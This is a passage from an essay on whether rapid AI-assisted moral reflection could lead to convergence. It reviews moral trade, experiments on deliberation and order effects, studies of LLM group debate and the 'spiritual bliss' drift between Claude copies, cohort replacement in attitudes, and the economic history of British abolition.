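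Much moral disagreement may also come from disagreement about facts. Two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia may both want to protect vulnerable patients but expect different consequences. AI should be very good at settling disputes like that, and at pointing out errors of logic that people recognise once they see them. But better knowledge also lets people pursue their goals more precisely, which can reveal differences they never noticed. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only people getting what they want will both build hospitals. Given enough technology, though, the first might give everyone a life of uniform bliss with hardly any desires, which the second could consider a disaster.

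Moral realism offers the strongest kind of attractor, because it could lead people who have little in common to the same view. Perhaps the arguments for the true view are much better than those for other views, or perhaps having a good experience inclines anyone to believe that it is good. If so, AIs and even aliens might converge with us. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this more plausible than the common belief that humans would converge with each other but not with aliens or AIs, because shared human preferences seem too vague to produce convergence on their own.

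They think people should mostly act as though broad convergence is possible, partly because their efforts would achieve more if it were. That may be sensible advice, but it isn't evidence that convergence will happen. Someone deciding whether to trust a fast reflection needs to know how likely convergence is as well as how good it would be.

### Trading instead of agreeing

The two authors are more hopeful about moral trade, in which people with different values make deals that each side thinks improve the world. For example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering. On a larger scale, most people might want a pleasant, familiar utopia while a minority wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach. Each side would get almost everything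 it wanted without persuading the other.

MacAskill previously estimated that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. According to the essay, some of these arguments raised his estimate to close to 10%, and further analysis lowered it to between 5% and 10%. On these figures, trade improves the outlook considerably but still leaves most of the possible value unrealized.

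In response to this pessimism, a reader in the Effective Altruism Forum's *Better Futures Discussion Thread* suggested that if humanity will probably miss the best futures, it might do better to improve society's ability to move from its current state to a better one. This would need much less convergence, because people can often agree on the next improvement without agreeing on the final destination.

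Trade works badly between people who want as much as possible of different things. Suppose two groups of utilitarians disagree about which experience is best, and each considers the other's choice worthless. If they divide the galaxies equally, each gets half of what it could have had, and with a thousand such groups, each gets a thousandth. They would do better with what Moorhouse and MacAskill call hybrid goods, which satisfy several views at once. People who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom could together create beings who are both very happy and very wise. But two groups devoted to different gods may have nothing to combine, even though their values look similar to an outsider.

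Threats could also undo much of the benefit. If Bob hates cruelty to animals and Alice doesn't mind it, she can threaten to mistreat many animals unless he gives her resources. Bob ends up worse off whether he gives in or she carries out the threat. On views that give suffering more weight than happiness, a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could cancel most of the good in the future. Trade also fails if a few people hold all the power, because there may be no one to bargain for the right view. It fails too if a majority bans something it doesn't care about but a minority values enormously.

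A deal could be easier to reach early. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that people who still lack ordinary comforts can get most of what they want with fairly few resources, while people who are immensely rich may go on wanting more without limit. Fast reflection could also help people work out sooner what to ask for. But an early deal would reflect today's distribution of power, and many people would have to agree to it before they had reflected enough to know what they were giving up.

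## Experiments on what deliberation does to moral opinions

Nobody can run a 10,000-year reflection to see whether people end up agreeing, but psychologists and political scientists have measured how thinking and talking affect moral opinions over minutes or days, and a few researchers have recently done the same with language models. Opinions moved in most of these experiments, and the direction often depended on things nobody would offer as a reason, such as which case came first or who else was in the room.

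### Philosophers and the order of cases

In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and a bystander can flip a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a heavy man in front of the boxcar. Many people accept flipping the switch but condemn pushing the man.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) showed such cases in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. The philosophers gave the two acts the same rating 54% of the time if they saw the switch first, and 73% if they saw the push first. For other academics the figures were 55% and 71%. People who have just condemned the push tend to rate the switch more harshly to match, while people who have just approved of the switch still condemn the push.

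The order of the cases also seemed to affect the philosophers' principles. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect, which would explain why the push is worse. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing the switch first, and 46% after seeing the push first. When the order of a second pair of cases favoured the same answer, the figures were 70% and 28%. Schwitzgebel interprets this to mean that many philosophers had picked a principle to justify a judgement they had already made.

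A commenter objected that ethics is supposed to work this way, since philosophers look for principles that fit their judgements about cases. This fairly describes reflective equilibrium, but here the judgements depended on the order of the cases. If a person adjusts her principles to fit those judgements, the order may also affect every conclusion she later draws from the principles.

Three years later, in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tried to eliminate the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of them to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the rest, with a median of 98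 seconds on the first case compared with 49.

The order effect didn't shrink. Across all participants, 24% rated the push and the switch the same when the switch came first, and 45% when it came second. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, the figures were 26% and 56%. That gap was bigger than the one among other philosophers, though the difference between the two groups could be chance. Neither familiarity with the trolley problem nor a stable prior opinion about it reduced the effect.

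The extra reflection did change some opinions. Participants who had to reflect rated the two acts the same 39% of the time, compared with 54% for the others. So thinking for longer made people more likely to distinguish the cases, but no less sensitive to the order. If members of a fast reflection changed their minds, its organisers couldn't infer that arbitrary features of their starting point were losing their influence.

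The evidence about principles is weaker. In 2015, philosophers endorsed double effect at almost the same rate in both orders, 59% and 62%, so the earlier result did not replicate. Philosophers may also have some advantage over other people. Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports a preregistered test of five ways of framing a moral case. Framing affected moral philosophers less than laypeople, but the difference was not significant. By a strict statistical standard, only one of the five framings individually had a significant effect on the philosophers.

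With AI, organisers could test for simple order effects by giving copies of a model the same cases in different orders, much as Gloor imagined. They couldn't try every order in a longer inquiry, because 20 arguments can be arranged in about 2.4 × 10^18 ways, but a sample would be enough to reveal a large effect.

### Like-minded groups and mixed ones

Discussion can make like-minded people more extreme, though it might also correct mistakes they make alone. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, studied this with 63 citizens of Colorado. People from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, met in separate groups to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative, an effect psychologists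 call group polarisation.

Sunstein and colleagues also report that the members of each group came to agree more with one another, while the views of the two cities moved further apart. An observer in either Boulder or Colorado Springs would have seen disagreement fade and might have concluded that discussion was leading people to the right answer, even though the answer was different in each city. To learn whether reflection makes people's views converge, a researcher has to compare groups that started with different views and never met.

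The study was small, and deliberative polls have found nearly the opposite. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample of the public reads balanced briefing material, talks in moderated small groups and questions experts. Participants answer the same questions in private before and after, and don't have to reach a verdict. James Fishkin and colleagues at Stanford ran one called America in One Room in 2019. More than 500 registered voters spent a long weekend discussing immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. Compared with a control group that stayed at home, Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the proposals that had divided them most. The share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to have to go home before they could apply to live in the country legally fell from about four in five to about two in five.

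The difference may come mostly from which arguments people hear. A woman in Boulder who supports a climate treaty for two reasons will probably learn several more from her neighbours and hardly any against it, whereas in a mixed group she would hear both sides. But the deliberative poll also had moderators, briefing papers and experts, so we can't tell from comparing the two experiments which of these differences mattered. The comparison does show that the way organisers set up a discussion can determine whether opinions spread out or come together, apart from how good the arguments are.

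The effect of deliberation also depends on the scale people use to express their judgments. *Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000) studied more than 500 mock juries, with over 3,000 members in all. When the juries set damages in dollars, their awards were systematically higher than the amount the median juror had favoured before the discussion, and discussion also made the awards more erratic. The researchers attribute the higher awards to arguments for a higher amount being more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. When jurors instead rated how severe the punishment should be, discussion raised the high ratings and lowered the low ones.

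Some questions for a long reflection are more like the dollar awards because their answers have no natural upper limit. One example is how many barely happy lives it takes to outweigh one excellent life. If larger numbers are easier to argue for than smaller ones, a group could drift upwards for a long time, with each member finding every step persuasive. This asymmetry in population ethics is a guess, but organisers could check for it before trusting the group's answer.

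### Ten early answers

People in the Colorado groups exchanged arguments. In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) showed that social influence can have large effects even without arguments. They randomly assigned 2,271 American Democrats and Republicans to ten separate "worlds" and asked them about 20 unfamiliar issues, such as robot lawyers and a ban on cryptocurrencies. Participants didn't talk to each other. In eight of the worlds, they could see which party had so far been more likely to agree with each statement, and in the other two they couldn't.

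The parties disagreed more than twice as much in the worlds where people could see earlier answers. But on 13 of the 20 issues, the party more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. For a random issue and a random pair of the eight worlds, there was a 49% chance that the parties had swapped sides.

Much of the outcome depended on who happened to answer first. The party gap among the first ten people to answer correlated at 0.67 with the gap among everyone who came after, which accounts for about 45% of the variation. The gap in the worlds without influence, a measure of how much the issue appealed to each party on its own merits, predicted the later gap much less well. The paper gives that correlation as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another.

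A second experiment, with 2,310 people, had more encouraging results. Before giving their opinions, participants had to choose the best explanation for their party's position and then compete for a $100 prize by predicting which party would agree more. Macy and colleagues had expected these tasks to strengthen social influence, but they weakened it. The correlation with the first ten answers fell to 0.42, and the correlation with the worlds without influence was 0.69. The researchers think the most likely reason is that the tasks drew attention to the content of the issues and away from what other people thought.

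The experiment deliberately used unfamiliar issues, so it provides little evidence about questions on which people already have firm convictions. But many questions about the far future are also unfamiliar. Hardly anyone has an opinion about how to divide galaxies among digital minds, and the first few prominent people to express one could determine which side everyone else takes. A fast reflection could reduce this risk by having participants write down their answers and reasons before they see anyone else's.

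### Language models discussing dilemmas

AI reasoners will need similar precautions. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave moral dilemmas to six language models, first alone and then in groups of two or three copies of the same model. The copies discussed each dilemma for six rounds with instructions to work towards a shared judgement. They rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it was to break a moral rule for the greater good, and each wrote a private reflection at the end.

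Groups were more willing than single models to harm one person directly to help more people, as in the push. Discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8 (an estimated effect of 0.594 in log-odds). Ratings did not change significantly in dilemmas where the harm was indirect, as in the switch. All six models shifted, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three.

Human groups also become more utilitarian when they discuss dilemmas, apparently because they give more weight to consequences. Why models shift is less clear. Keshmirian and colleagues say that discussion increased impartial concern for everyone's welfare, but most of the estimates they list for individual models on this measure are negative, while most of those for willingness to cause harm are positive. The shift itself is therefore more reliable than their explanation of it.

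The shift is surprising because the copies had the same training and the same dilemma, so they had no private information to share. Doctors may decide better after talking because each has seen different patients. The copies may still have produced arguments that a single copy would have missed. But the solo models reflected independently, without a comparable six-round exchange, so some of the effect may come from writing more or from the instruction to agree. The experiment also doesn't show whether the groups' answers were better. A utilitarian might welcome the change, but a believer in double effect would think it made the answers worse.

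When different models debate, how often each one revises its verdict also depends on the model and the format of the debate. In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates* (2025), Pratik Sachdeva and Tom van Nuenen had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate 1,000 everyday conflicts from an internet forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. When the models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 revised its verdict in at most about 3% of cases, while the other two revised theirs in 28% to 41%. When the models took turns, GPT-4.1 became much more likely to go along with the others. So the format could affect whether a model like GPT-4.1 determines a panel's verdict or follows the other models.

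In debates about questions with known answers, models can also abandon a correct answer to agree on a wrong one. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) found that they often did so after reading another model's faulty reasoning, and that accuracy sometimes fell as a debate went on. There is no reason to expect models to be better at resisting bad moral arguments.

There is less evidence on what longer reasoning does to one model's moral answers. In a small exploratory test, Claude Haiku 4.5 became less confident and less accurate on moral questions when prompted to reason more. But some of the prompts included instructions to argue against its first answer, which may have led it to change that answer regardless of how good it was. A better test would have the model reason for longer without instructing it to argue for or against its first answer.

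### Two copies of Claude with nothing to discuss

The system card for Claude Opus 4, the testing report published with the model in May 2025, describes 200 conversations that Anthropic ran between two copies of the model, each lasting 30 turns with no set topic. The copies nearly always began to discuss consciousness and their own existence. Most conversations then moved on to gratitude, cosmic unity and other spiritual themes, often with Sanskrit words and emoji, and some ended in near silence. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it hadn't trained the model to behave this way.

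The copies probably drifted toward cosmic unity because each matched the warmth and abstraction of the other's last reply and added a little more. They didn't argue their way to it, since neither had set out to investigate a claim about cosmic unity or had to defend one against objections. A small bias builds up quickly. If every reply covered 3% of the remaining distance to some theme, a conversation would be 60% of the way there after 30 replies.

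This makes it hard to test a fast reflection by running it many times and comparing the conclusions. Most of the 200 conversations ended in similar ways, but that probably shows only that the same model has the same tendencies each time. One way to check whether arguments or tendencies produced a conclusion is to challenge the arguments. If a group has concluded that totalism is true because of a particular proof, showing its members a flaw in the proof ought to make them less confident. If they keep moving towards the same conclusion with a new justification, the proof probably didn't lead them to it.

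Conversations that had no purpose are limited evidence about a group with a question to answer, since that group has something to focus on. Having a task does seem to help, but when Anthropic's testers gave the model specific tasks or roles, including harmful ones, about 13% of the conversations still reached the spiritual state within 50 turns. System cards for later Claude models, including Opus 4.6, report automated audits that score unprompted prayers, mantras and proclamations about the cosmos. A low score would be reassuring about spiritual language, but a conversation could just as easily settle on a theme that the audits don't score.

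### From a weekend to a century

The longest human discussion lasted a few days, and the philosophers in the trolley experiments had only minutes. An effect that dominates the first hour may fade over a century as people meet critics, notice inconsistencies or lose interest in their old opinions. It may also grow if early conclusions determine which books people read and whom they invite to the next meeting.

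An experiment with music shows how hard it is to tell which will happen. In the Music Lab study, on which Macy and colleagues modelled their political worlds, people chose unfamiliar songs to download after seeing what others in their world had chosen. Some songs became hits in one world and flops in another, which looked like strong evidence that early accidents decide the outcome. But a 2019 reanalysis by the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt found that the worlds were slowly converging on the ranking people produced without seeing others' choices. Each time someone downloaded an unpopular song because they liked it, the song rose in the charts and the next listener was more likely to try it.

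The political worlds showed no such convergence, but Macy and colleagues had designed them to make it unlikely. Participants saw only which party was ahead on an issue, not by how much, so one dissenter usually didn't change what the next person saw. The researchers don't rule out that the worlds would have converged eventually. Whether early accidents last may therefore depend on whether a group keeps a visible record of dissent. A reflection process in which only the majority view is published after each round would resemble the political worlds. Publishing the size of the minority and its reasons as well would make the process more like the music charts.

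Language models make longer experiments possible. A laboratory could start some groups of models with the case for totalism and others with the case against it, let them all debate for the equivalent of several years, and measure disagreement between and within the groups. If the groups converged only after they began exchanging arguments with each other, that would be a reason to connect them early. But connecting them would end their independence, so the laboratory would need to keep some groups apart until the end.

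## Persuading individuals and replacing generations

In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Thirty years later, support was so low that the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion, dropped the question. Some supporters had presumably changed their minds, and others had died. Sociologists call it cohort replacement when a society's average opinion changes because older people die and younger people with different views take their place.

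The third premise of the case for fast reflection is that moral thinking can do without generational replacement. AIs or emulations could argue a thousand times faster than people, but they would have no births or deaths unless someone arranged them. If societies improve their morals mostly by replacing people, a group with fixed membership might argue for millennia and hardly change its views.

### Age, period and cohort

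Three kinds of effect can make opinions differ between people or over time. An age effect comes from growing older, such as when people become more cautious after having children. A period effect reaches people of all ages at about the same time, and a war or a court ruling might cause one. A cohort effect is a lasting difference between people born at different times, usually because they grew up in different conditions.

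Surveys can't fully separate these effects, because a person's age is always the current year minus her birth year. Researchers who compare 30-year-olds with 60-year-olds are also comparing people born 30 years apart. If they follow one cohort for 30 years instead, its members grow older while the world around them changes. Suppose support for some reform depends on all three:

support = a × age + p × year + c × birth year

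Writing age as year minus birth year turns this into:

support = (a + p) × year + (c − a) × birth year

A survey can measure a + p and c − a, but it can't measure a, p or c separately.

In 1989, the sociologist Glen Firebaugh devised linear decomposition, a method that uses survey data to separate change within cohorts from change due to replacement. To get the change within cohorts, researchers estimate how fast support rises among people born in the same year and multiply that rate by the length of the period. To get the change from replacement, they estimate how much higher support is with each later birth year and multiply that by the shift in the population's average birth year.

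Suppose support rises by 1 point a year within each cohort and is 0.5 points higher for each later year of birth. Over 20 years, the average birth year moves forward by only 16 years because the population is ageing. Change within cohorts then contributes 1 × 20 = 20 points, and replacement contributes 0.5 × 16 = 8 points.

If growing older has no effect of its own on support, persuasion produced 20 points and generational turnover 8. But researchers would get the same numbers if people lost half a point of support with each year of age, events raised everyone's support by 1.5 points a year, and no generation differed from any other.

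They need other evidence to choose between these explanations. In *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations* (2024), the sociologist Turgut Keskintürk used household surveys from three countries and found that six changes in people's family and working lives had no substantive influence on their answers to 40 political questions. This makes a large age effect on political views less likely, though people's views may also change with age for other reasons.

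### Changing views of same-sex relationships

Between 1973 and 2018, the share of Americans who told the General Social Survey that sex between two adults of the same sex is "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8% to 58.3%. *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021) applies Firebaugh's method to 39,772 responses and attributes 27.2 percentage points of the rise to change within cohorts and 17.4 to younger cohorts replacing older ones. These are straight-line estimates, so they don't add up exactly to the observed rise.

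The balance changed a great deal over time. The yearly rates below come from dividing their estimates by the length of each period.

| Period | Within cohorts (points) | Per year | Replacement (points) | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 | −0.26 | 4.8 | 0.27 |
| 1991–2002 | 9.6 | 0.87 | 4.9 | 0.45 |
| 2002–2018 | 21.0 | 1.31 | 8.2 | 0.51 |

Generational replacement never added much more than half a point a year. At that rate, the whole rise would have taken about 90 years. Change within cohorts was more than twice as fast after 2002, but before 1991 it was in the opposite direction.

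Kranjac and Wagmiller see the beginnings of the later shift in the first period, when more tolerant cohorts were already replacing less tolerant ones. The results don't establish that the cohorts differed, because the method would also show a loss within cohorts and a similar gain from replacement if all generations were alike and people became less accepting as they aged.

The later change within cohorts is harder to explain away. Dawn Michelle Baunach, a sociologist who studied attitudes to same-sex marriage from 1988 to 2006, also found that change within cohorts mattered much more than cohort replacement. She told KCUR (2013), a public radio station, that 72% of Americans disapproved of such marriages in 1988 and that disapproval had fallen by almost half by 2010.

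Older people's views changed too. The Society Pages' *Same Sex, Different Attitudes* cites Pew Research Center polls in which support for same-sex marriage rose from 17% in 2003 to 31% in 2013 among people born between 1928 and 1945, and from 51% to 70% among people born after 1980. Danigelis, Hardy and Cutler (2007) found significant change within cohorts of people over 60 in General Social Survey data from 1972 to 2004, including in attitudes toward historically subordinate groups.

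Researchers know much less about what persuaded people. When Pew asked those who had changed their minds why they had done so, about a third said they had come to know someone who was gay. About a quarter said they had grown older, become more open or thought about the issue more. People are often wrong about their reasons for changing their minds, but if these answers are roughly right, extra thinking accounts for only a small part of the persuasion.

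### Asking the same people again

Most opinion surveys question different people each time, so they can't show whether an individual has changed their mind. Panel surveys can, because they question the same people repeatedly. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) uses them to test two accounts of how adults form opinions. In the first, people keep revising their views and the revisions last. In the second, people settle on a view early in life, and their answers vary around it from one survey to the next.

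The two accounts make different predictions about people who answer the same question three times over four years. If changes last, the second answer should predict the third better than the first does. If people have a settled view, the first two answers should predict the third equally well.

For example, 2,259 people answered three surveys that asked whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to get a legal abortion, and 257 changed their answer between the first and second. If all the changes had been mistakes or passing moods, about half of those people, or 129, would have repeated their new answer in the third survey, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey treat the extra 18 as evidence of lasting change. The number of people who changed their minds for good may be closer to 37, which is still less than 2% of the sample. If 37 people had done so and half of the other 220 had repeated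 their new answer by chance, the total would also be 147.

Of 183 questions asked between 2006 and 2014, 75 showed no sign of lasting change in people's answers. For most of the others, fewer than 1% of people seemed to have changed their answer permanently, and the figure never exceeded 5%. The clearest change was in confidence in the leaders of the executive branch, but the country had elected a new president between two of the surveys, so many of those who changed their answer were judging a different man by the same standards.

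Answers to more than half of the questions about race and about gender showed no lasting change. On some others, including whether companies should make special efforts to hire and promote women, only people under about 30 changed. Gay rights was the main exception, with lasting change on all six questions. Opinion on legalising marijuana was also shifting quickly in those years, but Kiley and Vaisey think this was mainly because of generational replacement.

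These results fit an earlier paper, *Cultural Fragmentation or Acquired Dispositions?* (Vaisey and Lizardo, 2016), which compared how much cohorts and periods each contributed to change over time on many survey questions. Cohorts mattered somewhat more overall, though some people changed their minds even on questions where cohorts mattered most.

Decompositions can show large changes within cohorts even when few individuals change their views, because small changes add up if they go in the same direction. If 1% of people adopted a view every two years and nobody abandoned it, support would rise by 10 points in 20 years. Kiley and Vaisey's method also can't detect a shift that moves everyone equally, and errors in recording people's answers make views look more settled than they are.

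Longer studies find more change, but still not much. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) analysed 428 questions from long-running panels. According to a summary by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, 297 of them showed some lasting change, but people moved by an average of only 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. If everyone moved that far in the same direction, an evenly divided public would be split about 53 to 47 a decade later.

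Edelmann and colleagues analyzed 609 questions from seven panels in five countries. After setting aside random variation in people's answers, they estimated that people changing during the study accounted for 9.4% of the remaining variation on the median question, and 26% at most. The rest came from differences that already existed between people. Those differences weren't necessarily set in childhood, since a person who changed her mind at 40 and joined a panel at 60 would count as stable. The newest study, *Incremental Predictive Gain from Change* (presented in August 2026), analyzed a British panel and found that allowing for lasting change did little to improve predictions of people's answers to several questions.

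Edelmann and colleagues found that, on more than 80% of the American questions, lasting change made up a smaller share of the variation among college graduates than among other people. The difference was usually small, but a panel of distinguished philosophers chosen for a long reflection might be more set in its views than a random group of citizens.

### Opinions that people seldom discuss

The people in these panels had done little deliberating. In *What're You Talking About?* (2025), Keskintürk, Kiley and Vaisey asked 2,117 American adults how often they discussed the subjects of 88 standard survey questions. Most people discussed most of the subjects less than once or twice a year, and the most common answer was "not at all" in the past year.

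The panel studies are weak evidence about people who would spend every day on a moral question. In the America in One Room experiment, one long weekend of discussion changed many Republicans' minds about immigration, but such a change would count as lasting in a panel study only if it persisted for years.

In *Generational Imprinting* (2025), Keskintürk found that this may depend on age. He used five surveys from 2016 to 2024 to follow white Americans' opinions of the police before and after the 2020 protests over the killing of George Floyd. Democrats and independents of all ages became more critical, especially the young, but the change faded among older people while it lasted among younger ones. If the same thing happened in a group of emulated adults, a good argument might persuade them, and they might later return to their old views without anyone having rebutted it. Organisers could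 check by asking the emulations the same questions again after a subjective decade, which would take less than four days at a thousand times human speed.

### Science and funerals

The same worry arises in science, where the physicist Max Planck wrote that a new truth gains acceptance because "its opponents eventually die" and a generation grows up that is familiar with it. If he was right about physicists, moral philosophers are probably no easier to persuade.

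In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied what happened to fields of biomedical research after a leading scientist died. They identified 452 eminent researchers who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61, and compared their fields with similar fields whose leading scientists were still alive. After a leading scientist died, their collaborators published less in the field and other scientists published more. In an earlier version of the paper, the estimated increase among non-collaborators was 8.6%. Many of these non-collaborators came from other fields and drew on different literature, and their papers were especially likely to be highly cited.

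This supports Planck only in part, because the study didn't test whether anyone had refused to accept a new truth. Outsiders seemed reluctant to challenge a famous scientist while she was alive, but the stars didn't seem to have used their influence over grants or journals to keep rivals out. A long reflection might get much of the same benefit without deaths by making its most prominent members step down regularly or by circulating arguments anonymously. But when a star's close collaborators controlled funding or publication, fewer outsiders entered the field even after the star had died, so removing one leader may not be enough.

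Planck's actual claim, that older scientists resist new theories, has held up poorly in tests. The best-known test, published by David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond in 1978, examined how British scientists received Darwin's theory of evolution. Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, reports that a study of 78 scientists' written opinions from 1859 to 1869 found that age had no influence on whether they accepted the theory. Other accounts of the 1978 work describe a weak influence. The journal also cites a study in which older geologists accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier concludes from cases like these that most scientists change their minds when the arguments are good enough.

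Young scientists may contribute more by trying out new ideas. Diverse: Issues In Higher Education reports that Mikko Packalen and Jay Bhattacharya searched biomedical papers for newly coined terms and found that early-career researchers were more likely to use them. A field could therefore need newcomers to explore new ideas even if its older members accept good ones once someone shows they work.

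This is harder to show in ethics. A philosopher who doubts that a billion barely happy lives have value can't settle the matter by measuring anything, whereas a geologist who doubted that continents move could look at measurements of the sea floor. The scientific cases suggest that experienced people can give up a lifelong view when the evidence is overwhelming. Moral arguments are seldom that strong, so old commitments may have more influence on what people believe.

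### Raising generations on a computer

If most people's moral outlook does settle by early adulthood, a thousand emulations of 60-year-olds would begin their reflection with their outlooks nearly fully formed. They could find contradictions and work out consequences, but they might never question an assumption they had all grown up with. Ten thousand subjective years of this would resemble a very long conversation within one generation more than 10,000 years of history.

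The organisers could instead let the emulations raise simulated children. At a thousand times human speed, a 25-year upbringing would take nine days, and 400 generations would take ten years. In the earlier formula for the total time, generational replacement would move from W, the world-paced work, to S, the serial work, since each generation has to grow up before it can raise the next. Generational change has been slow largely because human bodies take years to mature, and a simulation could remove that limit.

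Adding children wouldn't be enough if nobody left the debate. In a population of constant size and age structure, the average birth year moves forward by one year each year. If the same number of people join every year and nobody dies or retires, the average eventually moves forward by only about half a year each year, and the group keeps growing. The original members would also keep their reputation and authority. Retiring them from the debate would solve this without deleting anyone, but someone would have to pay to keep running a growing number of retired people.

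The simulated children would also need experiences to shape their views. Human generations differ partly because of events that nobody planned, such as the protests of 2020. In a simulation, the organisers would have to write such events themselves or let the simulated society produce its own. If they chose the schoolbooks and the crises, they would strongly influence what the next generation believed, and after a few generations the conclusions might be mostly the organisers' own. Leaving the society alone would avoid this, but then nothing would steer it towards better views.

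### Whether newer views are better

Generational replacement can change a society's moral views in any direction. A government that controlled the schools for 50 years could use it to bring back laws against interracial marriage, and separating the change in survey answers into persuasion and replacement would give much the same result as it does for a change we admire.

Turnover may still help. Older people may reject an argument because accepting it would mean admitting that they had done something terrible. Someone who has owned slaves for 40 years has a strong motive to find fault with the case for abolition, while a 20-year-old who never has can admit that it is right with little to lose. Turnover should help most where guilt, self-interest or habit keeps people from a better view, and do harm where the old know something the young don't, such as what it was like to live through a civil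 war.

Organisers could use simulated generations to tell these cases apart. They could raise several groups in very different ways, keep them separate, and give them all the same arguments against a view their elders held. If nearly all the groups rejected that view, the arguments would probably be part of the reason. If each group's verdict followed its upbringing, replacing the elders would only have replaced one inherited view with another. Organisers would first have to justify creating thousands of children to see what they came to believe.

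We have only a rough version of this test from history. After 1991, Americans who had grown up in different decades all became more accepting of same-sex relationships. This is some evidence that the change reflected more than one generation's tastes. But as Kiley and Vaisey point out, political leaders were also changing their positions between 2006 and 2014, and people of all ages may have been following them.

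### Starting an AI afresh

An AI could have some of the advantages of youth. Developers can start a new copy of a language model with no memory of earlier debates, so it has no reputation to protect or past mistakes to excuse.

But each new copy has the same training as the last, so it is less like a child than like a 60-year-old who has forgotten the past week. If the training left the model with a blind spot about animals, every new copy would have it too. A model trained on different material would be closer to a new generation, though the models that companies have trained separately so far make many of the same errors.

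Developers also have to decide what the new model should learn from the old one. A model trained mostly on its predecessor's conclusions will tend to repeat them, but without those conclusions it will have to rediscover whatever was right in them. Children face a milder version of this problem, because they hear the opinions of teachers and friends as well as their parents, and no single person selects everything they hear.

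Today's models may also not need turnover for the reason people might. A fixed group of people might refuse to change their minds, but language models in debates often give up correct answers after reading another model's bad reasoning. Steadily adding fresh copies to a group of such models could make things worse, because each newcomer could also be persuaded by a bad argument.

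## What sets the pace of moral revolutions

In 1688, four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, sent their fellow Quakers a protest against slavery, asking whether slaveholders would like to be treated that way themselves. Few later arguments improved on theirs, but the Quakers set the protest aside, and Parliament didn't vote to free the slaves in Britain's colonies until 1833. A language model could write a similar protest in seconds. Whether that would have freed anyone sooner depends on why abolition took another 145 years.

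A moral revolution is a large and fairly quick change in what a society permits or condemns. The best-studied example is the abolition of slavery. Historians still argue about how much of it was due to money, politics or conscience. The answer matters for fast reflection because faster thinking speeds up only some of these causes.

### Whether slavery had stopped paying

The historian Eric Williams gave the most famous economic explanation of British abolition in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that Britain's Caribbean colonies declined after American independence, while British business turned from supporting colonial sugar to favouring free trade. If he was right, Britain gave up slavery when it stopped being worth the money, and better moral arguments would hardly have made abolition come sooner.

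Drescher (1977), in *Econocide*, replied that slavery was at the height of its potential when Britain abolished the slave trade in 1807. He argued that public pressure forced the government to act against the country's economic interests. Most specialists now accept that the slave economy wasn't in long-term decline, though a few still defend Williams. In an exchange in The New York Review of Books, the economic historian Barbara Solow cited research by David Ryden showing that London's warehouses were full of sugar nobody would buy. The historian David Brion Davis answered that the war with Napoleon had disrupted exports, and that in 1806–07 Britain was supplying a larger share of the Atlantic's sugar and coffee than ever before.

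An industry can have a temporary glut while it grows, so the warehouses don't save Williams's argument. The historian Christopher Brown also told Wiblin that he knows of no case in the Americas where slaveholders gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable. Wyman-McCarthy (2023) notes in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* that the other half of Williams's thesis, about the rise of free-market ideas, has held up better.

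Money still affected the timing. Many members of Parliament who disliked slavery disliked confiscating property even more, and the planters' allies helped write the rules meant to restrain the planters. The 1833 act paid slaveholders £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending, and forced most of the people it freed to keep working for their former owners until 1838.

### From disapproval to a movement

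Many people in Britain disapproved of slavery long before they did anything about it. As Brown explains in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview about his book *Moral Capital* (2006), eighteenth-century readers who learned about the slave trade were often horrified and then carried on as before. He compares them to people today who know that meat production is cruel and eat meat anyway.

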